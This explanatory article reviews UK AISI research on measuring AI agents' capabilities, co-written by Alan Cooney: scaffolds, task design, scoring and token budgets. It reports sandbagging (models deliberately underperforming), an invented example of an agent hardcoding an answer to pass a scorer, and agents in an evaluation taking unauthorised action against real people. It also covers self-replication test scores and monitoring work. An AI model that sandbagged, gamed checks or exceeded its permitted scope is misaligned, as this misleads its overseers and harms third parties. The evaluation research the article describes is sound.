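# Alan Cooney's research on eliciting and measuring the capabilities of AI agents

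## What Cooney co-wrote and how an agent evaluation works

Alan Cooney is Head of Autonomous Systems & Control at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to its page *Alan Cooney*. AISI is the government organisation that tests advanced AI systems for risks to security and the public. Cooney also mentors for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its page, also titled *Alan Cooney*, lists his focus as control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy AI system could do) and monitoring.

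Cooney co-wrote four publications on how to test what AI agents can do. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools and reading their results before taking the next step. Measuring an agent is harder than marking a quiz because the result depends on both the model and the software around it. If evaluators supply poor software, they may wrongly conclude that a model cannot do something. Researchers use the term "capability elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance.

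### The four works

UK AISI offered to pay outsiders for new tests of autonomous systems and for agent scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent, in *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*, dated 5 November 2024 in its blog listing. The institute wanted more tests so that it could check a wider range of risks, and better scaffolds to bring out the upper limit of what models can do, so that testers did not underestimate them. The text is a call for applications and contains no experiments. Of the nine people who signed it, Jasmine Wang is listed first and Cooney last, and the others are Jacob Arbeid, Jay Bailey, Sid Black, Michael Schmatz, Oliver Sourbut, Mojmir Stehlik and Jessica Wang.

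The announcement sent applicants to an existing rulebook, *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, signed by Black, Arbeid, Bailey, Cooney, Sourbut, Schmatz and Jasmine Wang. The rulebook sets out what a new test must contain before AISI will add it to its collection, with the aim of keeping quality consistent. It is undated, but it cannot be later than the announcement. It also uses the name AI Safety Institute, which AISI dropped on 14 February 2025, as UK AISI notes on a later version of the bounty page.

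RepliBench, which Cooney co-wrote, followed on 22 April 2025, according to UK AISI's listing of its work on autonomous systems. It is a suite of tests for capabilities relevant to autonomous replication. This account does not draw on the paper's text.

The fourth work, *White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), is a blog post of 10 July 2025 giving a research update on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The team shared early results on detecting sandbagging, partly by examining the model's internal activity, and asked readers to treat the post like a colleague's lab notes. Its nine authors are Joseph Bloom, Jordan Taylor, Connor Kissane, Black, Jacob Merizian, Alex Zelenka-Martin, Arbeid, Ben Millwood and Cooney.

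### What Cooney can take credit for

In the sandbagging update's contribution statement, UK AISI credits the experiments to Bloom, Taylor and others and names Cooney as one of the post's two editors. He and Bloom also signed the introduction, which explains why the institute wants to detect sandbagging, but his name is not on any of the four results sections.

The team left no such statement for the Standard or the bounty. Everyone who signed the Standard also signed the bounty announcement, and Black, Arbeid and Cooney signed the sandbagging update as well, so the three documents look like the output of one working group. MATS describes Cooney as the leader of AISI's Autonomous Systems workstream, which assesses the capabilities and risks of systems from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A team leader may write most of a document like the Standard or may only approve it, and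 the list of names is consistent with either.

UK AISI tends to present such work as the institute's own. Looking back on its year, it used "we" for both the replication benchmark and the sandbagging experiments. Its broadest public account of test results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), lists more than sixty contributors. Cooney is not among them, though seven of his co-authors on the bounty, the Standard or the sandbagging update are. The report's findings are useful for testing the claims in the four works, but they are not Cooney's claims.

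He also co-authored a July 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), with some forty researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations. It discusses monitoring the reasoning that models write out before answering, which is more about overseeing models than measuring their capabilities. He may well have co-authored other work on measurement, or given talks about it, in 2025 and 2026, so four is a minimum.

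### One run, from instruction to score

In an invented example, evaluators want to know whether a model can repair a small program that should read a file of daily temperatures and print their mean. The file holds 12, 14, 16 and 18, so the program should print 15, but it stops reading one line too early and prints 14. The evaluators put the program and the file into a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and instruct the model to find the fault, fix it, and submit when the program works.

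AISI runs tests like this in Inspect, its open-source software for building and running evaluations. Inspect separates the task from the solver, the component that attempts it. The solver is usually an agent, but Meridian Labs' *Agents and Solvers*, the documentation for a package that works with Inspect, describes one that just executes a ready-made solution. For the temperature program, that would be a script containing the correct line of code. If the script failed, the evaluators would know their test was faulty. The separation of task and solver is probably also why Wang and colleagues wanted scaffolds written as Inspect solvers, since AISI could then try other people's scaffolds on its own tasks without rebuilding the tasks.

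A language model by itself only produces text and cannot open a file. The scaffold lets it do such things by adding a set of tools, a prompting procedure and error handling. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) includes all three in its definition of a scaffold. In this run the tools are a command line and Python, both of which UK AISI builds into Inspect.

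The model's first output is a request to list the files. The scaffold carries out the request in the sandbox, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then requests the program's contents. An Inspect agent's state is deliberately minimal. UK AISI's *Custom Agents* defines it as the conversation so far and the model's latest output, so apart from the files it has changed, the agent carries only this written record from one step to the next. The model's third request runs the program, which prints 14. The model tries to rewrite the faulty line, but its command contains a typing error. A crude scaffold might crash here, but a better one returns the error message like any other result. The model then corrects the command, runs the program again, gets 15 and submits.

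An agent's run usually ends when the model submits an answer. Inspect's ready-made ReAct agent, which takes its name and design from a research paper on combining reasoning with action, repeats this loop until the model calls a submit tool. By default, it accepts only one submission, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*. A model that never submits would run forever, so evaluators also set limits. UK AISI's *inspect_ai* includes settings that cap messages, turns, time and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The token cap is the agent's token budget.

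A scoring program then runs the repaired code on a second temperature file, which the agent has never seen, and compares the output with the known mean. The program gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Many of AISI's own agent tests use a "capture the flag" format, also so that they can be scored automatically. The agent must find a string of text hidden in a computer system, and a program can check the string.

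One success shows little, because the same model can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. For the Trends Report, UK AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at each task. If the repair works in seven attempts out of ten, the success rate for that task is 0.7. AISI then averaged the rates over all the tasks and worked out the margin of error from them:

standard error = (standard deviation of the task success rates) ÷ √(number of tasks)

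If an agent scores 0.7, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 on four tasks, its average is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.18. Most of the spread comes from differences in the tasks' difficulty, so further attempts at the same four would hardly narrow this wide margin, and only adding tasks would help much.

Evaluators commonly report the best of several attempts instead of the average, as UK AISI remarks in a note to the sandbagging update. Each of the four tasks above has at least one success in ten attempts, so the model would score 1.0 under that rule, compared with 0.5 when the same forty runs are averaged.

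### Why the score is not the capability

A model's capability, in the sense that matters for safety, is what it could do for somebody who set it up well. The score records what happened with one scaffold, one set of limits and one scoring program. Elicitation is the attempt to close the gap between the two. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI names five ways to go about it:

- rewording the prompts;
- adjusting settings such as temperature, which governs how predictable the output is;
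- giving the model further training on the kind of task in question;
- getting past the safeguards that make it refuse;
- improving the scaffold.

In 2024 the institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to get nearly as much out of a model as a well-motivated user might. Its December 2025 report likewise warns that AISI often could not train models further, did not use the maximum computing power per attempt, and did not always try scaffolds made for the task. A model's failure in these tests is therefore weaker evidence about its capabilities than a genuine success.

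A model can fail the repair task for reasons unrelated to its skill at repair. Python may be missing from the sandbox, the token budget may run out one step before the submission, or the model may mistake the temperature file for private data and refuse to touch it. In each case the scoring program records 0, as it would for a model that could not find the fault, and evaluators can tell the cases apart only by reading the transcript, the log of everything the agent wrote, did and got back. UK AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* describes refusals and tool faults among 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests. In the introduction they wrote for UK AISI, Bloom and Cooney warn that a score that is too low may lead developers to underestimate a model and put too few safeguards in place.

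A small flaw in the scoring program can make a score too high. If it tests the repaired code only on the original file, an agent that has worked out that the answer should be 15 can delete the calculation and make the code print 15. The agent then earns full marks for code that doesn't work on any other week's temperatures. Testing on the second file prevents this, provided the agent can't read that file too. Evaluators can also inflate a score by trying prompts on the temperature task until one works and then counting that task in the result. AISI guards against this by tuning its set-up on one group of tasks and testing on another.

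Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. More attempts, larger budgets and extra tools give a hindered model a fair chance, but they also give it more chances to find a shortcut. How much a shortcut distorts the result depends on how the attempts are scored. If an agent fails nine times and passes once by printing 15, its average for the task rises from 0 to 0.1, which a careful reader might dismiss. Under the best-of-ten rule, that one pass makes the task count as solved.

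Sandbagging also makes a score too low, but the cause is in the model, so better tools would not fix it. In the repair run, a sandbagging agent would notice the missing line and deliberately leave it out, and its transcript might look like an honest failure. If the evaluators count the best of ten attempts, the agent has to fail all ten to hide its ability, because a single correct repair would reveal it.

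## Designing tasks that measure autonomy

Many of the errors that make a score misrepresent a model's capability are introduced when someone writes the test. Black and colleagues list precautions against these errors in the *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*. Some are requirements that a test must meet for AISI to accept it, and the rest are recommendations. Black and colleagues explain only some of the precautions, so readers must partly infer the purpose of the others.

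### Requirements

Developers must build every test in Inspect from AISI's template, and scoring must be fully automatic. Automatic scoring is faster and more consistent than human graders, who may mark the same answer differently on different days.

The test's description file must contain a canary string, a long sequence of characters unlikely to occur anywhere else. Tests that circulate online can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall the solutions instead of working them out. If the string turns up in a training set, the test is probably there too. Someone has to search for the string, though, and it cannot prevent a leak. AISI also makes leaks less likely by reviewing submissions in private copies and keeping accepted tests in a private collection.

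Developers must also show that their test is solvable. They supply a log of a human or a frontier model (one of the most capable available) completing at least one sample (a single instance of the test). If the test has distinct categories, they supply a log for each. The logs are needed because every model scores 0 on an impossible task, just as it would on one that is too hard. In the temperature example, the test would reject every correct repair if its figure for the known mean were wrong.

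Developers must read the logs of a frontier model's run for tool faults and write unit tests for any custom tool or scorer. Unit tests are short programs that check one piece of code on inputs with known results. A unit test for the temperature scorer might submit one correct repair and one wrong one, and confirm that they receive 1 and 0. If the test fetches outside material, such as a dataset, another check must confirm that the material arrives.

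To protect the public, a test must not encourage an agent to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world. A developer who wants to measure a dangerous skill therefore has to simulate the setting or test a harmless part of the skill. Either approach makes the test less realistic. In the Trends Report, UK AISI describes its self-replication tests as simplified versions of real actions and warns that success in them does not guarantee success in a real setting.

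The solvability rule sets a low bar, since a category of a hundred samples could qualify with ninety-nine of them broken. *LifeVal* (2026), which tests agents on consumer tasks and shows no sign of drawing on the Standard, has a stricter procedure. Its tasks go through at least three rounds of human review, including a check that each task is possible with the information provided. Alongside this review, one model attempts each task and a second attributes each failure to the scoring criteria, the instructions, the environment or the first model.

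An apparently unsolvable task can do more damage than a false 0. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Some agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI cautions that the faults do not fully explain this, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. AISI does not connect that evaluation with the Standard, which covers its autonomy tests. It is now adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. The Standard does not require this, so a sample that somebody completed by a shortcut would satisfy its rule.

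### Recommendations

Most of the advice on whether a test measures the right thing is optional. Black and colleagues recommend that each test measure one capability and contain nothing else that could make a model fail, such as an overly strict answer format. An agent that repairs the temperature program and prints "15.0" has completed the task, but a scorer that accepts only "15" records a failure.

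Mixing capabilities also makes success hard to interpret, because one average can combine very different skills. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's report on its own work, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026. By kind of work, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

The main score should be pass or fail, with secondary scores for detail. A pass is easier to interpret than a mark of 60% for partial progress, which might mean almost anything, and evaluators can compare pass rates across different tests. But in a debugging task, an agent that finds the faulty line and mistypes the correction gets the same 0 as one that never opens the file. A secondary score for finding the line would distinguish them.

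Black and colleagues would limit a language model's grading to checking whether an answer matches a known one. A model could, for example, match "fifteen degrees" to 15. They discourage asking a model to rate work on a numerical scale, citing known problems with accuracy and bias. A known answer leaves less room for the model's own preferences to affect the grade.

Developers should also fix the exact version of all software and replace websites and other changing resources with static copies. If a library changes between one model's test and the next, a difference in scores may reflect that change rather than the models. This matters most when evaluators make claims about trends by comparing models released years apart. The text lists this rule as a recommendation, although it says that versions "must be pinned".

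Before building a task, developers should ask an expert how they would do it. Experts often have tools and methods that make a job easier than it looks to outsiders. Without this advice, a developer may misjudge the difficulty, test irrelevant steps or deny the agent a tool that any professional would use. Black and colleagues warn that these mistakes can lead developers to severely underestimate the agent. For the same reason, they recommend using Inspect's basic agent as the solver unless a custom one would do materially better.

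A developer can therefore meet every requirement with a test that measures the wrong thing. AISI probably limited its requirements this way because a reviewer can check a log or a canary string in minutes, but may lack the knowledge to judge whether a task resembles expert work.

### Long tasks and their parts

Autonomy matters most in long tasks, where an agent must complete a project without help. These tasks are hard to score informatively because a single mistake can reduce the score for the whole attempt to 0. For long evaluations with several independent steps, Black and colleagues recommend a separate subtask for each significant step, plus one end-to-end task.

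Suppose an agent must find the right data file, repair the program, run it on a year of temperatures and put the results in a table. If the steps are independent, so that success at one does not change the odds at the next, the chance of finishing is the product of the four success rates:

chance of finishing = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

The agent finishes the task 24% of the time if it succeeds at each step 70% of the time, and 66% of the time if it succeeds at each step 90% of the time. Because a 20-point gain per step raises the end-to-end score by 42 points, somebody who saw only the end-to-end scores might mistake steady progress for a sudden jump.

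| Success rate on each of four steps | Success rate on the whole task | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | 92% |
| 50% | 6% | 52% |
| 70% | 24% | 6% |
| 90% | 66% | under 0.01% |

An agent that completes each step half the time is more likely than not to fail all ten end-to-end attempts, and then it scores the same as an agent that can do nothing. Subtasks let evaluators tell the two agents apart and see which step is the obstacle.

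Ten attempts give a blurred picture even when some succeed. For repeated attempts at a single task,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true success rate and n the number of attempts. With a true rate of 24% and ten attempts, the standard error is about 13.5 percentage points, so the agent could easily score 10% or 40%. Evaluators could instead run each subtask ten times and multiply the four results. That takes roughly the same amount of agent work and brings the error down to about 10 points, but the answer is right only if the steps really are independent.

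Subtasks are often not independent, because errors carry over. When evaluators run a subtask by itself, they give the agent a clean starting point. In a full run, the agent starts from its own earlier work, which may contain a fault it has not noticed. Suppose an agent has a 70% success rate on each step of a four-step task when the steps are tested separately. If earlier faults lower that rate to 50% on each of the last three steps, the agent finishes the full task 9% of the time instead of 24%.

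Agents can also recover from mistakes, which pushes the result the other way. An agent that discovers during the year-long run that its repair was wrong may go back and fix it. If it could detect every failed step and retry it once with the same odds, its success rate per step would rise from 70% to 91%, and it would finish the run 69% of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, attribute the growing length of the tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Testing subtasks separately misses any recovery in which an agent fixes an earlier step's mistake during a later step.

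Successes may also cluster on the same projects. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent attempts ten projects, each with four steps, and scores 70% on every step. If it fails on the same three projects each time, it finishes the other seven, and its end-to-end score is also 70%. If its failures fall on different projects at each step, it may finish none. Four subtask scores of 70% are thus compatible with any end-to-end rate from 0 to 70%, even before accounting for errors that carry over or for recovery.

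UK AISI tested models on designing plasmids, small rings of DNA. The models could retrieve the sequences they needed from online databases but struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. A test of retrieval alone would have missed these errors.

In late 2025, the best scores on UK AISI's self-replication tasks, taken from RepliBench, were 80% for obtaining a model's files, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for copying the model onto it and 70% for keeping access. Their product, 22%, does not estimate a model's chance of replicating itself, because the four scores may belong to different models and a real system would have to complete the actions in sequence while remaining undetected. UK AISI does not multiply the scores, and it judged in its December 2025 report that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

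METR does not count a task as long if it splits easily into independent pieces. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who knows the earlier attempts can understand. The Standard's advice fits such work badly because a developer writing a subtask for the fifth fix has to invent the state the first four left the system in, and an agent that chose different fixes would never have reached that state.

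### How long a test stays hard

When models pass nearly everything in a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them. Evaluators call this saturation. Black and colleagues recommend tasks that are theoretically possible but hard enough that they probably won't saturate for 12 to 24 months. They also favour tasks with adjustable difficulty. For instance, a developer could keep adding faults to the temperature program as models improve.

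UK AISI's later results show how demanding that target is. On software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, the best models of late 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By mid-2025 the rate was over 40%. On its self-replication tests, the best score rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Neither set of tests had saturated. The dates refer to the models' release rather than the tests' creation, so they don't give the lifespan of any test. UK AISI also doesn't say which of the tests followed the Standard. Still, the software results show that the best models can go, in under two years, from almost always failing a task to often completing it.

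In 2026, METR's task suite reached its limit a little over three months after it was enlarged. METR uses the suite to measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On 8 May it added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

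Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't, to set lower and upper bounds on the model's ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving too few failures to estimate the upper bound precisely. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

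Agents quickly become able to solve most of a longer test, perhaps because a small gain in reliability at each step lets them finish much longer tasks. If steps are independent, an agent that succeeds at 90% of them has less than a 50% chance of completing seven in a row. At 99%, the chance doesn't fall below 50% until 69 steps. When models make a tenth as many errors per step, evaluators need tasks about ten times as long to get the same failure rate. The exact figures would change if errors carried over to later steps or agents recovered from them. Longer tasks also cost more to prepare, since METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them to learn how long they take. A larger token budget can let agents solve most of a test sooner, because it changes how difficult a task they can solve, as UK AISI reported in July 2026.

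The solvability rule is also harder to follow for difficult tasks. If a frontier model can supply the proof that a sample is solvable, models have already begun to solve the test. Otherwise a human expert must do the work, which is expensive for tasks that take days. Developers therefore have the most reason to skip the proof on the hardest tasks, where a score of 0 is also hardest to interpret.

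METR responded in November 2026 with new measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that are more open-ended than those in the original suite, and tasks that would take humans far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

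### Adopters and the limits of automatic scoring

At least one group of evaluators has adopted the Standard. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) write in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that they follow it in running inspect_evals, a public collection of more than seventy tests. They cite its rules on unit tests and outside resources, and they read logs to confirm that humans or frontier models can complete samples. AISI helped to create the collection and funded its maintenance, so this is weak evidence of wider influence. AISI has since published a broader guide to its methods, the *Engineering Playbook*.

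The collection's maintainers offer some support for the advice on consistency. They check new versions of existing tests by trying to match the published results to within 5%. Abbas and colleagues report that mismatches are fairly common because researchers leave out details such as the exact model settings. They also warn that a shared collection can spread one faulty test to many users, and that standardisation might discourage new methods.

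There appears to be no published criticism of the Standard itself, but critics have attacked METR's tests for using automatic scoring, which AISI requires. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's researchers acknowledging that such scoring restricts the form of solutions and tends to make tasks less open-ended. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical pass-or-fail judgements bias tests towards clear-cut tasks. METR has evidence for part of this complaint, because its agents did substantially worse when it graded their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

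For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs by hand. Newsroom America reports that they considered none of the designs useful. AISI could not have accepted this test under the Standard because it required human grading. A language model could have scored the designs automatically, but Black and colleagues advise against that too.

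## Getting a model's best performance: scaffolds and token budgets

Even on a well-designed task, a model scores low if evaluators equip it badly, so Wang and colleagues used their bounty announcement to seek other people's scaffolds. They argue that if rules are to rest on capability thresholds, policymakers need to know the upper limit of what a model can do, and testing with a weak scaffold underestimates that limit.

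Whether the upper limit matters for a threshold depends on whom the rule is meant to stop. A model that can copy itself across the internet is dangerous even if only one skilled user can get it to do so, but a rule about casual misuse depends more on what ordinary users can get a model to do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (AISI, July 2025) notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. The upper limit is therefore different for each of them.

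In its 2024 guidelines, METR set the more modest target of measuring what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Evaluators start with the best scaffold they have and sort the remaining failures by cause. If a failure, such as a refusal or a crash, has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, they correct it or count the run as a success. They leave failures like faulty reasoning about a technical concept, which have no obvious fix, uncorrected. This spares evaluators from building a perfect scaffold, but they must judge which failures are easy to fix. METR called its guidelines informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

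### The bounty's terms and results

At first, AISI left the size of payments to its own discretion. In a revised announcement, it said it expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional work. People who reached the second stage with a proposed evaluation would also get £2,000 for computing costs. These rates applied to evaluations, and the terms for scaffold developers were in a separate document.

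AISI extended the first deadline from 30 November to 14 December 2024 because interest was higher than expected, and set a final deadline of 15 March 2025 for finished work. It does not appear to have published how many people applied, who it paid or which scaffolds it acquired. Its blog listing, which runs to late October 2026, contains no follow-up post. There is no public evidence that the bounty produced a better scaffold, but AISI keeps accepted tests private, so the lack of published results doesn't show that the bounty failed.

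### A basic agent by default

In the Standard, Black and colleagues require much less than a state-of-the-art scaffold. Inspect's basic agent is the default unless a custom solver would do materially better. This makes scores easier to compare. If every model attempts the temperature repair with the same agent, no model scores higher just because an engineer spent an extra month on its scaffold. AISI can also run a new model on its whole collection without adapting a separate solver for each test.

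The same default can hide what a model could do with better support, and it may hide more for some models than for others. Suppose model A repairs 40% of faulty programs with the basic agent and 65% with a custom one, while model B repairs 50% and 55%. An evaluator who used only the basic agent would rank B first, although a skilled user would repair more programs with A.

Black and colleagues do not say how large an improvement is "material", and a developer can't measure the improvement without building the custom solver first. A developer who never builds one will usually conclude that the basic agent is good enough. Running both agents and publishing both scores would avoid the problem, but would take more work.

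AISI's 2025 protocol standardises how researchers search for improvements to an agent, rather than the agent itself. Under its checklist, researchers must establish a baseline, run a pilot, fix obvious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They must also avoid leaking test data and report negative results, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Two teams that follow the checklist may still end up with different scaffolds, but readers can see how much effort each team put into improving its agent.

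### How much a better scaffold adds

In its Trends Report, UK AISI later measured how much a weak scaffold lowers performance on SWE-bench, a public test in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. For each period, AISI compared the strongest model in a simple ReAct agent with the strongest agent built outside AISI. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffold brought "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

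UK AISI does not say whether the 40% increase is relative or in percentage points. If the simple agent solved 30% of the tasks, a relative increase would take it to 42%, and an increase in percentage points would take it to 70%. Even the smaller increase would matter to someone deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. UK AISI adds that new models in a simple agent have historically failed to match the previous generation's best agent.

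The comparison probably overstates what a typical scaffold would add on a new task. SWE-bench is public, so developers can tune their agents to it, and UK AISI picked the agent that had done best. The chart also omits token budgets. A scaffold that generates several repairs and chooses one uses more tokens than a simple agent, so part of its advantage may come from the extra tokens.

By late 2025 the gap was closing. UK AISI was unsure whether scaffolds had become less useful, or whether the benchmark was close to saturation and scaffold developers had not caught up with the newest models. Later criticism of the benchmark makes the narrowing harder to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The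 Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the subset, so at least 16% of the subset has such tests. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

UK AISI does not say which version of SWE-bench it used. If the tasks in that version had similar faults, they would have lowered both agents' scores, so they are unlikely to explain the large gap of late 2024. They could explain much of the later convergence, because two agents near the same artificial ceiling will score alike. The comparison therefore still supports the claim that in 2024 a simple scaffold could seriously understate a model's capabilities, but it provides little evidence on whether that is still true.

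METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) provides better evidence on recent models. Claude Code and Codex are the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. METR compared them with its default scaffolds on its enlarged task suite, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and neither product appeared to do better than the defaults. Those defaults are ReAct and Triframe, which consults a language-model agent as an advisor before every action. On these tasks, at least, a competent evaluator with a fairly simple scaffold would have lost little performance by not using the companies' products. The result covers only two models and mostly software work, and a scaffold made for a specific task might have done better.

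### How long an agent may keep trying

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Black and colleagues discuss token budgets. The omission probably mattered little in 2024. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many models until recently stopped making progress early in a run because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly made runs more expensive.

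For that study, published in March 2026, AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Each ran part of its private collection of cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used compaction, which shortens the history of a long run to fit, and Irregular used a similar method.

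Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the agents succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra tokens. AISI cautions that it could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, and that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

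McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the effect extends beyond cyber tasks. Cooney is not one of the five authors, who all work at AISI. They ran six models on five benchmarks with the same ReAct-style scaffold, attempting each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the agent was told whether each answer it submitted was correct. In the other, it was told only that the answer had been received. They also reused data from two cyber evaluations, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

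The table compares the score at each benchmark's usual budget with the score at the larger budget, averaged over the six models and both conditions. Where published budgets vary, the highest is treated as the usual one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
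| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

The two large averages have wide margins, which McFadyen and colleagues put at about 10 points either side for the exam and 11 for mathematics. The mathematics result is also based on only 12 problems, each worth about 8 points.

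The gain depends heavily on the starting budget. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's July 2026 summary of the research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows gains of around one point or less on the same benchmarks because it starts from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after the agents had already made most of their progress. An evaluator would badly understate these models' performance on software tasks by stopping at 1 million tokens, but not by using the most generous published limits.

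Scores on HealthBench hardly changed with longer runs. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. An agent that has printed 14 instead of 15 for the mean temperature can see its mistake and try again, but an agent giving medical advice has no program to run. McFadyen and colleagues also say that their scaffold may have suited HealthBench badly, or that the model grading the answers may have been unable to recognise better ones.

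### Attempts, feedback and what counts as success

Two evaluators can use the same number of tokens and still get different scores. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers per run, but stopped a run when three or more answers in a row were essentially the same. Compared with the first answer alone, repeated submission added between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points when agents were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they were not.

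These scores are generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. A user could get the same benefit with a program that picks out the correct answer, but without one might receive twelve answers and not know which to trust. In the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted.

Evaluators can also divide the budget among several fresh attempts. Replacing one long attempt with ten short ones, while keeping the total number of tokens constant, raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, with a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On SWE-Bench Pro the rate rose only from 67% to 70%, and splitting the budget helped only when the total was close to its 30-million-token cap. An agent repairing software must first read the code and run the tests, and ten attempts repeat that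 work ten times. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse.

### Capability as a curve

A single score reports one point on a curve that relates success to spending. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a is a constant and b is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. A government that saw only the 5% score might decide that the model was well short of a dangerous threshold.

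The curve also helps a reader tell a model that has reached its limit from one that evaluators stopped too soon. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply it is still rising at the largest budget:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

A model that scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 62% at 10 million is improving at 6.6 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Anything under 1 point counts as a plateau. All six models were still improving at the token cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten on AISI's capture-the-flag cyber tasks. The threshold is easy to pass, though, since two late successes are enough on a benchmark of 100 tasks with five runs each.

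Low token budgets can also distort comparisons between model generations. Newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently. Using fewer tokens helped only on some benchmarks. Harder tasks also tend to need more tokens. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled human would need. It found that when a task takes a human ten times as long, an agent needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones where newer models could improve most.

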